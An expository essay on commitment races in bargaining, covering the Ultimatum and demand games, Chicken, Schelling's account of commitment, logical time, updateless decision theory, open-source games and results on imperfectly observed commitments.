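# Commitment races in bargaining: who gains from moving first in logical time

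## Bargaining games, commitments and logical time

A commitment race is a bargaining situation in which each side gains by committing itself before it learns what the other has committed to, so both commit earlier than is good for them collectively. The idea comes from a small puzzle in which a person and a perfect predictor have $10 to divide, and neither gets anything if their demands total more than $10. The person demands $9. The predictor foresees this and demands $1, because it would get nothing if it asked for more.

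The predictor reasons far better than the person but gets only a tenth of the money. This can be described as the person moving first, even if neither spoke or acted earlier by the clock. The predictor took the person's demand as given, while the person ignored what the predictor would ask for. Judging that description takes mostly ordinary game theory, plus a looser notion called logical time, which orders decisions by how they depend on one another.

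### Three games

In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a sum of money. The responder can only accept or refuse, and there is no second offer. For a sum c and an offer x, Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, gives the payoffs as c − x for the proposer and x for the responder if the responder accepts, and 0 for each if the responder refuses. If the sum is $10 and the offer is $1, accepting gives the proposer $9 and the responder $1.

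John Nash studied the demand game in 1953. Economists also call it divide-the-dollar. Two players each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's number, so neither goes first. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets what it named; otherwise both get 0. Demands of 6 and 4 pay 6 and 4, demands of 5 and 4 leave a dollar unclaimed, and demands of 6 and 5 leave both players with nothing. The opening puzzle is a demand game in which one player can foresee the other's number.

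Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other. Each can swerve or keep going, and each wants the other to swerve. Many sets of payoffs fit this story. The table below keeps to the $10 scale and lists the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Go straight | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Going straight earns 9 instead of 5 if the other driver swerves, but swerving earns 1 instead of 0 if the other driver goes straight. A real crash is much worse than losing a dollar, and many versions of the game put a large negative number in the last cell, but the pattern of incentives is the same.

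### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

A best response is an action that maximizes a player's payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the rest. In symbols, if aᵢ is player i's action, a₋ᵢ is everyone else's and uᵢ is player i's payoff, then uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every other action xᵢ available to player i. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that this definition is static. It identifies the outcomes that no single player would want to leave, but does not describe how the players reach them.

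The economist Roger Myerson gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the belief would undermine itself. This is a strong argument when a game has exactly one equilibrium, but Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that it does not determine what to predict when there are several.

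That problem is acute in the demand game. If the players split the 10 as 7 and 3, the player who asked for 7 would get nothing by asking for 8, since 8 and 3 make 11, and only 6 by asking for 6. Likewise, the player who asked for 3 would get nothing by asking for 4 and only 2 by asking for 2. The same reasoning applies to every exact split, so all eleven, from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0, are equilibria. (At the two ends, the player with nothing is indifferent, because no demand could earn it anything.) There is also a twelfth equilibrium, in which both demand 10 and get nothing, since neither can gain by changing its demand alone. Equilibrium therefore rules out all pairs of demands that total less than 10 and nearly all that total more, but it does not determine which exact split the players will reach, whether 9 and 1, 5 and 5, or 1 and 9.

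Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving earns 5 − 4p on average and going straight earns 9(1 − p). A driver is willing to randomize only when these are equal, which happens when p is 4/5. Each driver therefore goes straight 80 percent of the time, so they crash 64 percent of the time and earn $1.80 each on average.

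Myerson analyzes a similar game in which two people can each claim or leave an asset worth V, and both lose c if both claim it. With V at 99 and c at 1, each player in the random equilibrium claims 99 percent of the time, and the expected losses from conflict cancel the expected gains from the asset. He interprets the other two equilibria as property rights, where one player holds back because everyone understands that the other owns the asset. This shared understanding is an example of what Schelling called a focal point. When a game has several equilibria, anything that draws the players' attention to one of them, such as custom, precedent or a round number, can lead them to expect it and therefore play it. In the demand game, an equal split is an obvious focal point, but for reasons outside the payoffs.

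Order of play narrows things down, at least on paper. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point at which the players know everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect, in the sense the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, if the players' plans are also an equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones that play never reaches. The Ultimatum Game shows what the extra condition does. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under $5 and the proposer offers $5. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing and a higher one would waste money. One can build a similar equilibrium around any other amount. Now look at the subgame that follows an offer of $1. The responder has a choice between $1 and $0, and the plan to refuse is no longer a best response. Subgame perfection therefore requires the responder to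 accept every positive offer, and a proposer who works this out offers $1. (An offer of $0 can also survive, since a responder who gets nothing either way may as well say yes.)

The condition removes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 1 and the incumbent earns 5. If it enters, the incumbent can cooperate, which earns each of them 2, or fight, which leaves both with 0. If the firm believes the incumbent will fight, it stays out, and the incumbent never has to carry out the threat. But once the firm has entered, the incumbent earns more by cooperating. The threat is therefore not credible, and the subgame perfect outcome is entry followed by cooperation.

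Subgame perfection can also eliminate the demand game's surplus equilibria if we change the rules. Cetemen and Karagözoğlu (2013), in *Implementing equal division with an ultimatum threat*, replace the harsh penalty for overshooting with a second stage, in which the player who made the smaller demand proposes how the two should give up the excess. If the players demand $6 and $7 of $10, the excess is $3. The player who asked for $6 can propose that the other give up all of it, and the other accepts, because $4 is better than nothing. Since the smaller demand gets paid in full, each player wants to undercut the other, and when the money is finely divisible the only subgame perfect outcome is half each. This result depends on the second stage, and in the games that matter for commitment races, players usually don't get one after a clash.

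### Commitment and credibility

A threat that subgame perfection rules out can become credible if the player making it can remove its own later choice. A commitment is a decision that fixes how an agent will act later, even if acting that way will then leave it worse off. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), built its account of bargaining on such decisions. Its thesis was the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw the idea in practice all the time.

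In his leading example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows how much the buyer values it. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" achieves little, because both of them know that he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any price above that, he would now gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so his best response is to refuse. Once the buyer shows him the contract, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

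Schelling notes that this works only if the seller knows about the bet and has not made a similar one of his own. The third party must also be hard to reach, or the seller can pay him a modest sum to release the buyer. To isolate the problem of rival commitments, Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If the two parties talk face to face, whoever first says "$16,000, cross my heart" or "$19,000, cross my heart" wins, and the other can only take the offer or refuse it. If they bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. Then there is no sale, although both would have preferred one at any price between the two they had named.

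The example with the letters also shows that what a party knows can matter more than when it acts. A bargainer who cannot receive messages has an advantage if the other side knows this, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. Likewise, a person who expects a threat should show disbelief, or be out of town, before the other side commits to it. Once the threat has been made and cannot be withdrawn, not knowing about it no longer helps him. Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident. A bargainer who commits leaves that chance to the other party, who then has to use it.

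Weakness can help a bargainer when it visibly removes the option to give way. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Similarly, a negotiator is in a stronger position if his board has forbidden him to pay more and can't meet again for months than if he has full authority. These examples don't make stupidity or poverty an advantage in general, since a clever or rich party can sometimes arrange to have no way to back down too.

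Myerson shows that a continuing relationship can create credibility as a contract does, but without an outside enforcer. Two players first play a round in which they each get 30 if both are friendly, and a player who turns aggressive against a friendly partner gets 50. They then play a second game with two equilibria, a good one worth 50 to each player and a bad one worth 20. Suppose they both expect the good equilibrium after a friendly first round and the bad one after anything else. A player who turns aggressive gains 20 in the first round but loses 30 in the second, so neither does. The threat to switch to the bad equilibrium is credible because, once both players expect it, playing it is each player's best response.

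### Logical time

Schelling's bargainers have to display their commitments, for example by showing a contract or sending a letter. An agent that can work out what another will do doesn't need to be shown, and then the order in which the two act by the clock may have little to do with which of them is responding to the other. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from 1969. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicts that a person will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she predicts that the person will also take an open box holding $1,000. She acts before the person chooses, but what she does depends on what the person will choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the predictor and the person to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will both show 7336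 for 6288 + 1048 if they work properly, though neither sends the other a signal. Likewise, the prediction and the choice agree because both follow from the way the person decides.

"Logical time" is the name for this kind of order. Abram Demski's LessWrong post *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) introduced the term to a wider audience. Its first example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays the game forward in her head, finds that she loses in a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Her actual move depends on the outcome of a game that was never played on a board, so it is logically later than that imagined game. In general, a decision is logically later than whatever it took into account. Agent A is logically first relative to agent B if B takes A's decision as given and A's decision does not depend on B's.

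Predicting someone therefore means trying to be later than they are in logical time, and two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later. abramdemski observes that being later is not always better. In Chicken it is better to be earlier, because a driver who has foreseen that the other will go straight can only swerve. A Nash equilibrium looks strange from this point of view, because each player's action is a best response to the other's, as if each came after the other. Demski calls this "loopy" and leaves open whether the problem is the loop or the picture of time that makes it seem odd.

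Demski's second illustration is a program that proves theorems one after another, for instance in order of proof length. The logical time of a fact is when the program proves it. Demski defends the word "logical" because, although mathematical truths do not come into being at any moment, a program has to derive some before others. The model also shows how two agents can disagree about who is first. A predictor that reasons from stronger axioms than an agent may find a short proof of what the agent will do. The agent sees only that the predictor finishes early, and concludes that it cannot influence the prediction. But an outside observer can see that agents who act as though they controlled the prediction would do better.

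None of this defines logical time in a way that one could compute with. abramdemski calls it an informal aid to intuition, warns readers not to take it too seriously, and does not want anyone to formalize it separately from the question of which logical facts depend on which. In practice, there is no agreed way to check a claim that one agent "moved first in logical time", so the argument has to rest on what each agent computed and what it used.

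An agent is logically aware if it knows that others may reason about its reasoning. Such an agent knows that its position in logical time is at stake. In the Ultimatum Game, an unaware responder who is offered $1 considers only whether $1 is better than nothing. An aware responder also considers that the proposer may have worked out its answer before deciding what to offer, in which case its willingness to accept $1 could be the reason it was offered $1. Whether it should act on that thought depends on its decision theory.

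### Four responses to a $1 offer

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that will cause the best outcome. The offer has already been made and refusing cannot raise it, so a causal agent accepts the $1.

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Before the offer, the agent might welcome the news that it refuses low offers. But once it has seen the $1, it would learn from refusing only that it had lost a dollar, so it too accepts.

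Under timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure, including in a proposer's reasoning. But the agent still updates on what it observes, so on the usual reading it treats an offer of $1 that has already arrived as fixed and accepts it.

An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, before it saw any offer. If it then thought it likely that proposers would predict its answers, it refuses the $1, because a policy of refusing $1 brings better offers.

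The kind of case that motivated the updateless answer makes it seem less perverse. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers an agent with $100 and a predictor who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is always right, an agent that pays on heads ends with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses always ends with $100. But to an agent that has seen heads and updated its beliefs, paying just loses $100. Dai's agent still pays because it judges each answer by its consequences across all the possibilities, including those its observation seems to rule out.

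The same reasoning can reverse the usual outcome of the Ultimatum Game. Suppose the responder's policy is to refuse anything below $9, and the proposer predicts this perfectly and chooses the offer that maximizes its own payoff. The proposer offers $9 and keeps $1. The responder acts second in physical time but still gets the share that subgame perfection assigns to the proposer. Whether the policy is a good choice depends heavily on what the responder believed beforehand about the proposers it would meet, since the policy earns nothing against one that offers $1 regardless.

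Such a responder commits without Schelling's bet. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about functional decision theory, their later relative of the timeless and updateless theories. An agent that follows it doesn't need binding precommitments, because it can adopt whatever disposition is best on the spot. But a proposer with the same ability can resolve never to offer more than $1, whatever it predicts about the responder. The order in which the two make their resolutions in physical time doesn't determine which one gives way, because each may have taken the other's resolution into account in forming its own, or may have refused to consider it.

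## How to tell who moves first in logical time

We can find the logical order of two decisions by asking whether each would have been different if the other had been. Suppose Ann and Bob are bargaining. If Bob would have chosen differently had Ann done so, but Ann would have made the same choice even if Bob had chosen differently, then Ann is logically first. This is one of four possible cases, since each decision may or may not depend on the other.

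| Would Bob's decision change if Ann's did? | Would Ann's decision change if Bob's did? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ann is logically first |
| No | Yes | Bob is logically first |
| No | No | Neither is first |
| Yes | Yes | The decisions form a loop |

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an online essay from January 2024, distinguishes the same four relations by which way information flows. Game theorists already call two moves "simultaneous" in this sense if neither player knows the other's action when choosing, even if one player acted a week before the other.

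### Three versions of a $10 offer

In the Ultimatum Game the proposer always speaks first, but the logical order can vary. Suppose offers are in whole dollars and both players care only about money.

A responder that decides after seeing the offer will accept $1 if offered $1 and $4 if offered $4. The proposer is logically first, so it offers $1 and keeps $9.

Now suppose the responder has fixed a minimum of $9 and the proposer knows it. As with the updateless responder, the proposer offers $9 and keeps $1. If the minimum had been $6, the proposer would have offered $6. The responder set its minimum without consulting the proposer's plans, so it is logically first.

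Finally, suppose the proposer has resolved to offer $1 and the responder to refuse anything under $9, and neither knows the other's policy. Neither policy would change if the other were different, so neither player is first, and both get nothing. The game is then much like the demand game, with the proposer demanding $10 minus its offer and the responder demanding its minimum, except that any surplus goes to the responder. For example, a proposer who offers $5 to a responder who would have taken $3 still hands over $5.

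One of these situations can easily turn into another. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an online essay, Adam offers Becky a share of $100. Like Schelling's house buyer, Becky binds herself with a bet, under which she will owe a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99. But Adam can bind himself first by ruling out any offer that high, so both have a reason to race.

The result of the test also depends on what we count as a decision. A proposer who offers $1 to an ordinary responder does so because it expects the responder to accept, and it would offer more if it expected a refusal. If we compare general rules instead of single acts, a responder with the rule "accept anything" could count as first, since the proposer adapts to that rule. That responder would then be first and still do badly, because its rule invites low offers. For bargaining, it is more useful to look at the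 decision about how much to insist on. A responder with a $9 minimum has made that decision before the offer arrives, while one who waits for the offer has not.

A player can also have partial knowledge of the other side's policy. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder has a $9 minimum with probability q and will otherwise accept any offer. Offering $1 earns the proposer $9(1 − q) on average, and offering $9 earns it $1 for certain. The proposer therefore offers $9 only if q is above 8/9, or about 89 percent.

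Who is logically first depends on where that probability comes from. If the proposer examined this particular responder, the responder's own policy influenced the estimate, so the responder is logically first. If the proposer relied on figures for responders in general, this responder would have received the same offer whatever its policy was. It may still get $9, but only because other responders are stubborn, and it would have lost nothing by dropping its own minimum.

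Many predictions fall between these extremes. In the Parfit's Hitchhiker puzzle, a driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and will give him a lift only if he can be trusted to pay on reaching town. In abramdemski's version, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Ekman judges the traveler from experience with other people, so the general link between faces and behavior is logically earlier than both Ekman's judgment and the traveler's decision to pay. The traveler can influence the judgment only to the extent that his way of deciding shows in his face.

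### When the rules fix the order

Standard models of bargaining avoid most of these difficulties because both players know the rules, which specify who moves when and who sees what. In the best-known model, which Ståhl introduced in 1972 and Rubinstein developed in 1982, the players take turns making offers. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he makes the next one, and so on until someone accepts. Delay is costly because a dollar received one round later is worth only δ dollars now, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1.

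Let x be the share that a proposer expects to keep. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he becomes the proposer and gets x a round later, which is worth δx to him now. Ann therefore offers him δx, and he accepts. She keeps 1 − δx, which must equal x because she is the proposer, so x = 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 0.53 of the total and the responder about 0.47. The advantage comes from the responder's impatience and disappears as δ approaches 1.

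Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, added one step to this model. Before each round, both players simultaneously choose a minimum share, and each sees the other's choice before the offer. Neither can agree to less than their chosen minimum during that round. If the round ends without a deal, the commitments lapse and the players can choose new ones. Committing costs a small amount that rises with the share. As this cost approaches zero and the possible number of rounds grows, the players' shares are swapped, so the first proposer gets δ/(1 + δ) and the responder gets 1/(1 + δ).

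Ann, who is about to propose, has no use for a commitment, because she could make the same offers without one and save the cost. Bob knows this, so he commits to the largest share that she would rather grant him than wait for the next round, and she grants it. Bob is logically first because her offer depends on his commitment, while his commitment does not depend on the offer she had planned.

The table shows what this does to $10 when δ is 0.9, money is finely divisible and commitments cost almost nothing.

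| Rules | First proposer | First responder |
|---|---|---|
| One offer, no commitments | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| One offer, commitments beforehand | $0.00 | $10.00 |
| Alternating offers, no commitments | $5.26 | $4.74 |
| Alternating offers, commitments before every round | $4.74 | $5.26 |
| Alternating offers, commitments before the first round only | $4.26 | $5.74 |

The responder does best in alternating offers when the players can commit only once. If they can commit in every round, a proposer who lets the first round fail becomes the responder in the next and can use the same tactic. This makes waiting more attractive to her, so Bob, the current responder, has to leave her a larger share.

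The reversal depends on everyone knowing in advance who will make the next offer, and on commitments lasting only one round. Miettinen and Perea note that if Bob had any chance of being the proposer, Ann would want to commit too. In an earlier model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, where commitments outlast the round, both sides try to commit to the entire pie. Agents who meet without the 2015 model's rules therefore can't assume that they will have its clear logical order.

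### When each predicts the other

Two agents who try to predict each other, and so compete to be later in logical time, may both answer yes to the test. If they predict by simulation, they never finish, because Ann's simulation of Bob contains Bob's simulation of Ann, which contains another simulation of Bob, and so on.

Proofs can avoid the regress. For this reason, *acausal normalcy*, an essay about agreements between agents who cannot communicate, recommends that such agents use arguments to reason about each other. The standard example uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the open-source version, each player hands the choice to a program that can read the other program's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can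 prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S.

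*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* contrasts the FairBots with players in an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous game, who never learn each other's choice in time to use it. The FairBots reach mutual cooperation by using each other's choices, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

Loops can also occur in the demand game. Suppose each program works out what the other will demand and asks for the rest of the $10. Then all eleven whole-dollar splits, such as 7 and 3, are consistent with both rules. But if each program tries to demand a dollar more than the other, no pair of numbers is consistent. A program that searches for a proof will find none and fall back on its default action. The essay calls the first kind of loop stable and the second unstable.

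In a loop neither side is first, but the outcome can depend on which consistent answer the programs look for. RaifBot, a mirror image of FairBot, defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though their rule looks more generous than FairBot's, because the same self-referential reasoning that lets two FairBots prove they will both cooperate lets two RaifBots prove they will both defect. The author therefore suggests giving the proof search a list of acceptable outcomes in order of preference. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. In the demand game their lists conflict, since Ann would put "Bob demands $1" first and Bob would put "Ann demands $1" first. If one player wrote their program after reading the other's, they would have to adapt to it or risk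 getting nothing, so the contest becomes one over who writes their program first.

Real predictors also may not form exact loops. FairBot's proof search is an idealization, and most predictors have to work from patterns. abramdemski discusses logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves with more computing time. Such a predictor can forecast an agent that thinks for much longer than it does by studying what similar agents did in similar situations. But a forecast made without running the agent's full computation can be wrong, so the agent's actual decision always adds a little information. Demski concludes that this breaks the loop.

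If that is right, the apparent circle consists of four steps: Ann's forecast of Bob, Bob's forecast of Ann, and their two decisions. Each decision depends on a forecast, and each forecast depends on how the other person tends to behave. Ann's general habits can therefore influence Bob strongly, even if a last-minute change of mind would have almost no effect on him. Both may also forecast wrongly, and then their demands may be incompatible.

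### Refusing to look

An agent can influence the order of moves by choosing what to learn. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes each agent as learning about the others on its own timeline. At any point, an agent that only weighs consequences gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far, which gives the others a reason to race to commit.

A critic objected in the discussion that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, and that the other side can avoid learning of it. In Chicken, a driver might throw out her steering wheel to show that she can't swerve, but her opponent can wear a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither gains anything by throwing out the wheel. The critic then added a scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. If each driver has a blindfold and a scanner, they are playing the ordinary game again, and still have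 no reason to throw out the wheel. Agents who meet only through prediction seem to have an even simpler defense, since either can decline to simulate the other.

Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner does worse against one with only a blindfold, because only the driver with the scanner can still react. Both drivers might also leave their scanners at home because each expects the other to carry one, and then crash. The critic answered that leaving the scanner at home helps only if the other driver knows, which again requires communication.

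But if Ann blindfolds herself by declining to simulate Bob, he can still see her, and he sees that she will act on her prior beliefs whatever he does. Kokotajlo concludes that refusing to look is much like a commitment, which she makes in the hope that he will notice it and adapt. By the test, Ann moves first if Bob looks, because his decision will then change with hers, while hers would not change with his. If he also refuses to look, neither is first, like the proposer with a $1 offer and the responder with a $9 minimum. The critic is right that a commitment works only through what the other side knows, but a blindfold is another way to compete to move first. Schelling's advice to be out of town before a threat arrives was similar.

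A commenter on Demski's post about logical time suggested that an agent could calculate its opponent's exact behavior but refuse to examine certain parts of the result. The agent would then remain logically earlier than only those parts.

A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, proposes deliberate blindness as the main remedy. An agent should finish choosing its commitment before reading the other side's. According to the essay, the agent has little need to hurry, provided it doesn't think for so long that others lack the resources to predict the result. The author soon had doubts, one of which was that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while working out what to commit to.

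The more serious problem was an exception that a blindfolded agent would have reason to add. Suppose a responder plans to refuse anything under $5. It could decide to accept $1 after all from a proposer who fixed that offer regardless of whether the responder would make this exception. Against that proposer, the exception earns $1 instead of nothing. It also seems to attract no new low offers, because it doesn't cover proposers who make low offers in response to it. But if responders reason this way, a proposer who blindly commits to offering $1 keeps $9. The exception depends on the test for logical order and rewards exactly those proposers who pass as first. The author conceded that this might restart the race.

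### When the other side can't see clearly

Agents who predict each other usually see each other's commitments with some risk of error, because forecasts are fallible. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) concludes that even a slight risk of error removes the first mover's advantage.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) includes a simple game that illustrates the reasoning. Two firms sell the same good, and the leader chooses how much to produce before the other firm does. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

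| | Follower produces a moderate amount | Follower produces a small amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader produces a large amount | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader produces a large amount, the follower does best by producing a small amount, and the leader earns 7. If the follower can't see the choice, the leader earns more with moderate output whatever the follower does, so both produce a moderate amount and earn 6 each.

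Now suppose the follower's report of the leader's choice is wrong 1 percent of the time. If everyone expects the leader to choose large output, a follower who receives the report "moderate" will conclude that it is mistaken and produce a small amount anyway. But then the leader can earn 10 instead of 7 by switching to moderate output, so he would not choose large output as expected. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes is the one where both produce a moderate amount. By the test, the leader no longer moves first, because the follower responds to what she believes he will do and would not change her decision if his actual choice changed.

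A cost of observing the leader has the same effect as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if she could not observe him. A follower who is already certain what the leader did has no reason to pay to check. Predicting an opponent takes computing time, so the result applies quite directly to logical time.

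van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. In the game above with 1 percent noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses large output about 99.5 percent of the time. A report of "moderate" is then sometimes true, so the follower can't dismiss it. She answers it with moderate output about three times in four, which is enough to stop the leader from cheating more often. The leader earns about 6.98, almost as much as with perfect observation.

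Later work found that this rescue is common but not universal. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that in all but exceptional games, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise. The rescue fails in a setting described by Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, where the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

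Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to the premise that the follower is certain about the leader. In practice she will have some doubt about his preferences or rationality, so she learns something by looking, and he can gain by being seen. In their version, the follower sees the leader's choice either perfectly or not at all, and the leader knows only the probability p that she sees it. If an uninformed follower expects large output, the leader earns 7 by producing it. By switching to moderate output, he would earn 6 if she sees his choice and 10 if she doesn't, or 10 − 4p on average, so he has no reason to switch if p is at least 3/4.

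So commitment can survive a 25 percent chance that the follower sees nothing, even without randomizing, while a 1 percent chance of a false report is enough for Bagwell's argument to apply. If the follower's observations are never false, she can't dismiss what she sees as an error. For a predictor, it seems better to know when a forecast has failed than to make forecasts that are nearly always right but never certain.

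Laboratory evidence favors Bagwell's critics. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 120 economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. Each of the three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers. With 1 percent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the committing action in the first round and 19 did in the fifth, when 18 of their 19 followers gave way. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise at that level made leaders hesitant at first, much as Bagwell would predict, but they moved away from his equilibrium as they gained experience. In the group with no noise, the number fell from 15 to 14, and the experimenters suspected that the students had become bored.

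Noise has a different effect in the games at the center of commitment races, such as Chicken. By Bagwell's theorem, the leader can get only the pure equilibria of the simultaneous game when the follower's view of her move is noisy. The game between the two firms has only one, which is worse for the leader than commitment. Chicken has two, and in each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. A driver who moves first can still get $9 by going straight if the other expects it. But if both expect her to swerve, the other will dismiss a noisy report that she is going straight, so she does best to swerve and gets $1.

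## What the early committer gains, and in which games

A driver who moves first in Chicken can win $9 by going straight. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that prizes like this push agents who care only about consequences into committing too early, sometimes with disastrous results. He called his claims strong but weakly held, and ended by saying he was not certain the problem was big. Each of the several steps in his argument is open to a different objection.

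### Kokotajlo's argument

The agents in the argument choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. If Bob deliberately leaves Ann a choice between $1 and nothing, she takes the $1, even though she knows he did it on purpose. Ann is a best responder, which Kokotajlo calls a "coward", meaning that she treats Bob's commitment as fixed and picks whatever then pays her most.

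Kokotajlo allows that an agent will refuse a demand if giving in would invite enough further demands, as a child may refuse to give a bully lunch money. Reputation can justify refusing even if a refusal has only a modest effect on what others do. If Ann refuses an offer of $1, she loses $1 today, but she gains $4 if her refusal gets her $5 instead of $1 from the next person she meets. A one-in-three chance of that gain is enough to make refusing worthwhile. But Kokotajlo thinks that in some encounters the stakes are too high, or the effects on reputation too small, for reputation to protect the agent.

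Repeated dealings don't guarantee better terms either. According to the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, repeated games between patient players have a wide range of equilibria, including very unequal ones. In the demand game, for example, a split of 9 and 1 in every round is an equilibrium.

Kokotajlo also calls these agents "bullies", because they make demands of anyone they expect to give in without retaliating. He doesn't think most people behave like this. During a board game, a friend told him roughly, "I commit to making you lose if you do that move," and Kokotajlo did not comply. He suspects most people would have found the threat unsportsmanlike and compliance cowardly.

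When two such agents meet, the one that learns of the other's commitment before making its own gets the small share, so each wants to commit first. But an agent that commits sooner has less time to learn about the world, the other agent, and which demands are reasonable.

Agents also have a reason to wait, since it is risky to act drastically before thinking. The argument implies only that they commit sooner than they otherwise would, not that they commit immediately. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is strongest among agents who bargain by predicting each other, because they can't bluff and others may already be responding to their thoughts. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had no way to bind himself.

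He compares the situation to the centipede game. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player can either pass or take the larger of two piles of money, leaving the other pile to the opponent. Taking ends the game, and passing doubles both piles. Suppose the piles start at $4 and $1, Ann goes first, and there are four turns.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes on turn 1 | $4 | $1 |
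| Bob takes on turn 2 | $2 | $8 |
| Ann takes on turn 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Bob takes on turn 4 | $8 | $32 |
| Both always pass | $64 | $16 |

On turn 4, Bob would take, because he prefers $32 to $16. Ann foresees this, so on turn 3 she would take $16 rather than wait for $8. Bob would therefore take $8 on turn 2 rather than wait for $4, so Ann takes $4 on turn 1 rather than wait for $2. The game ends on turn 1, although both would have received far more if they had kept passing.

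In the comparison with the centipede game, passing stands for learning more and taking for committing. The two agents would do better together if both waited, but each wants to stop just before the other does. The comparison is loose, because the reasoning in the centipede game starts from a last turn known to both players, and thinking has no obvious last turn. Two agents can also each commit without knowing the other has, whereas the centipede game can't end with both players taking at once.

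The table lists the main claims in the argument, with an objection to each.

| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| An agent that learns of a commitment gives in to it. | A policy of refusing may pay better, and people often refuse. |
| An agent will exploit anyone who gives in. | People who can bind themselves may not press their advantage. |
| The other side will learn of the commitment. | The other side can decline to look. |
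| An agent that thinks for longer ends up responding to one that thinks less. | A strong reasoner can ignore what it has worked out. |
| Committing early pays. | The other side may have committed too, and a clash may cost more than the commitment could gain. |
| Agents will commit before they know enough. | What they would learn by waiting may be worth more than being first. |

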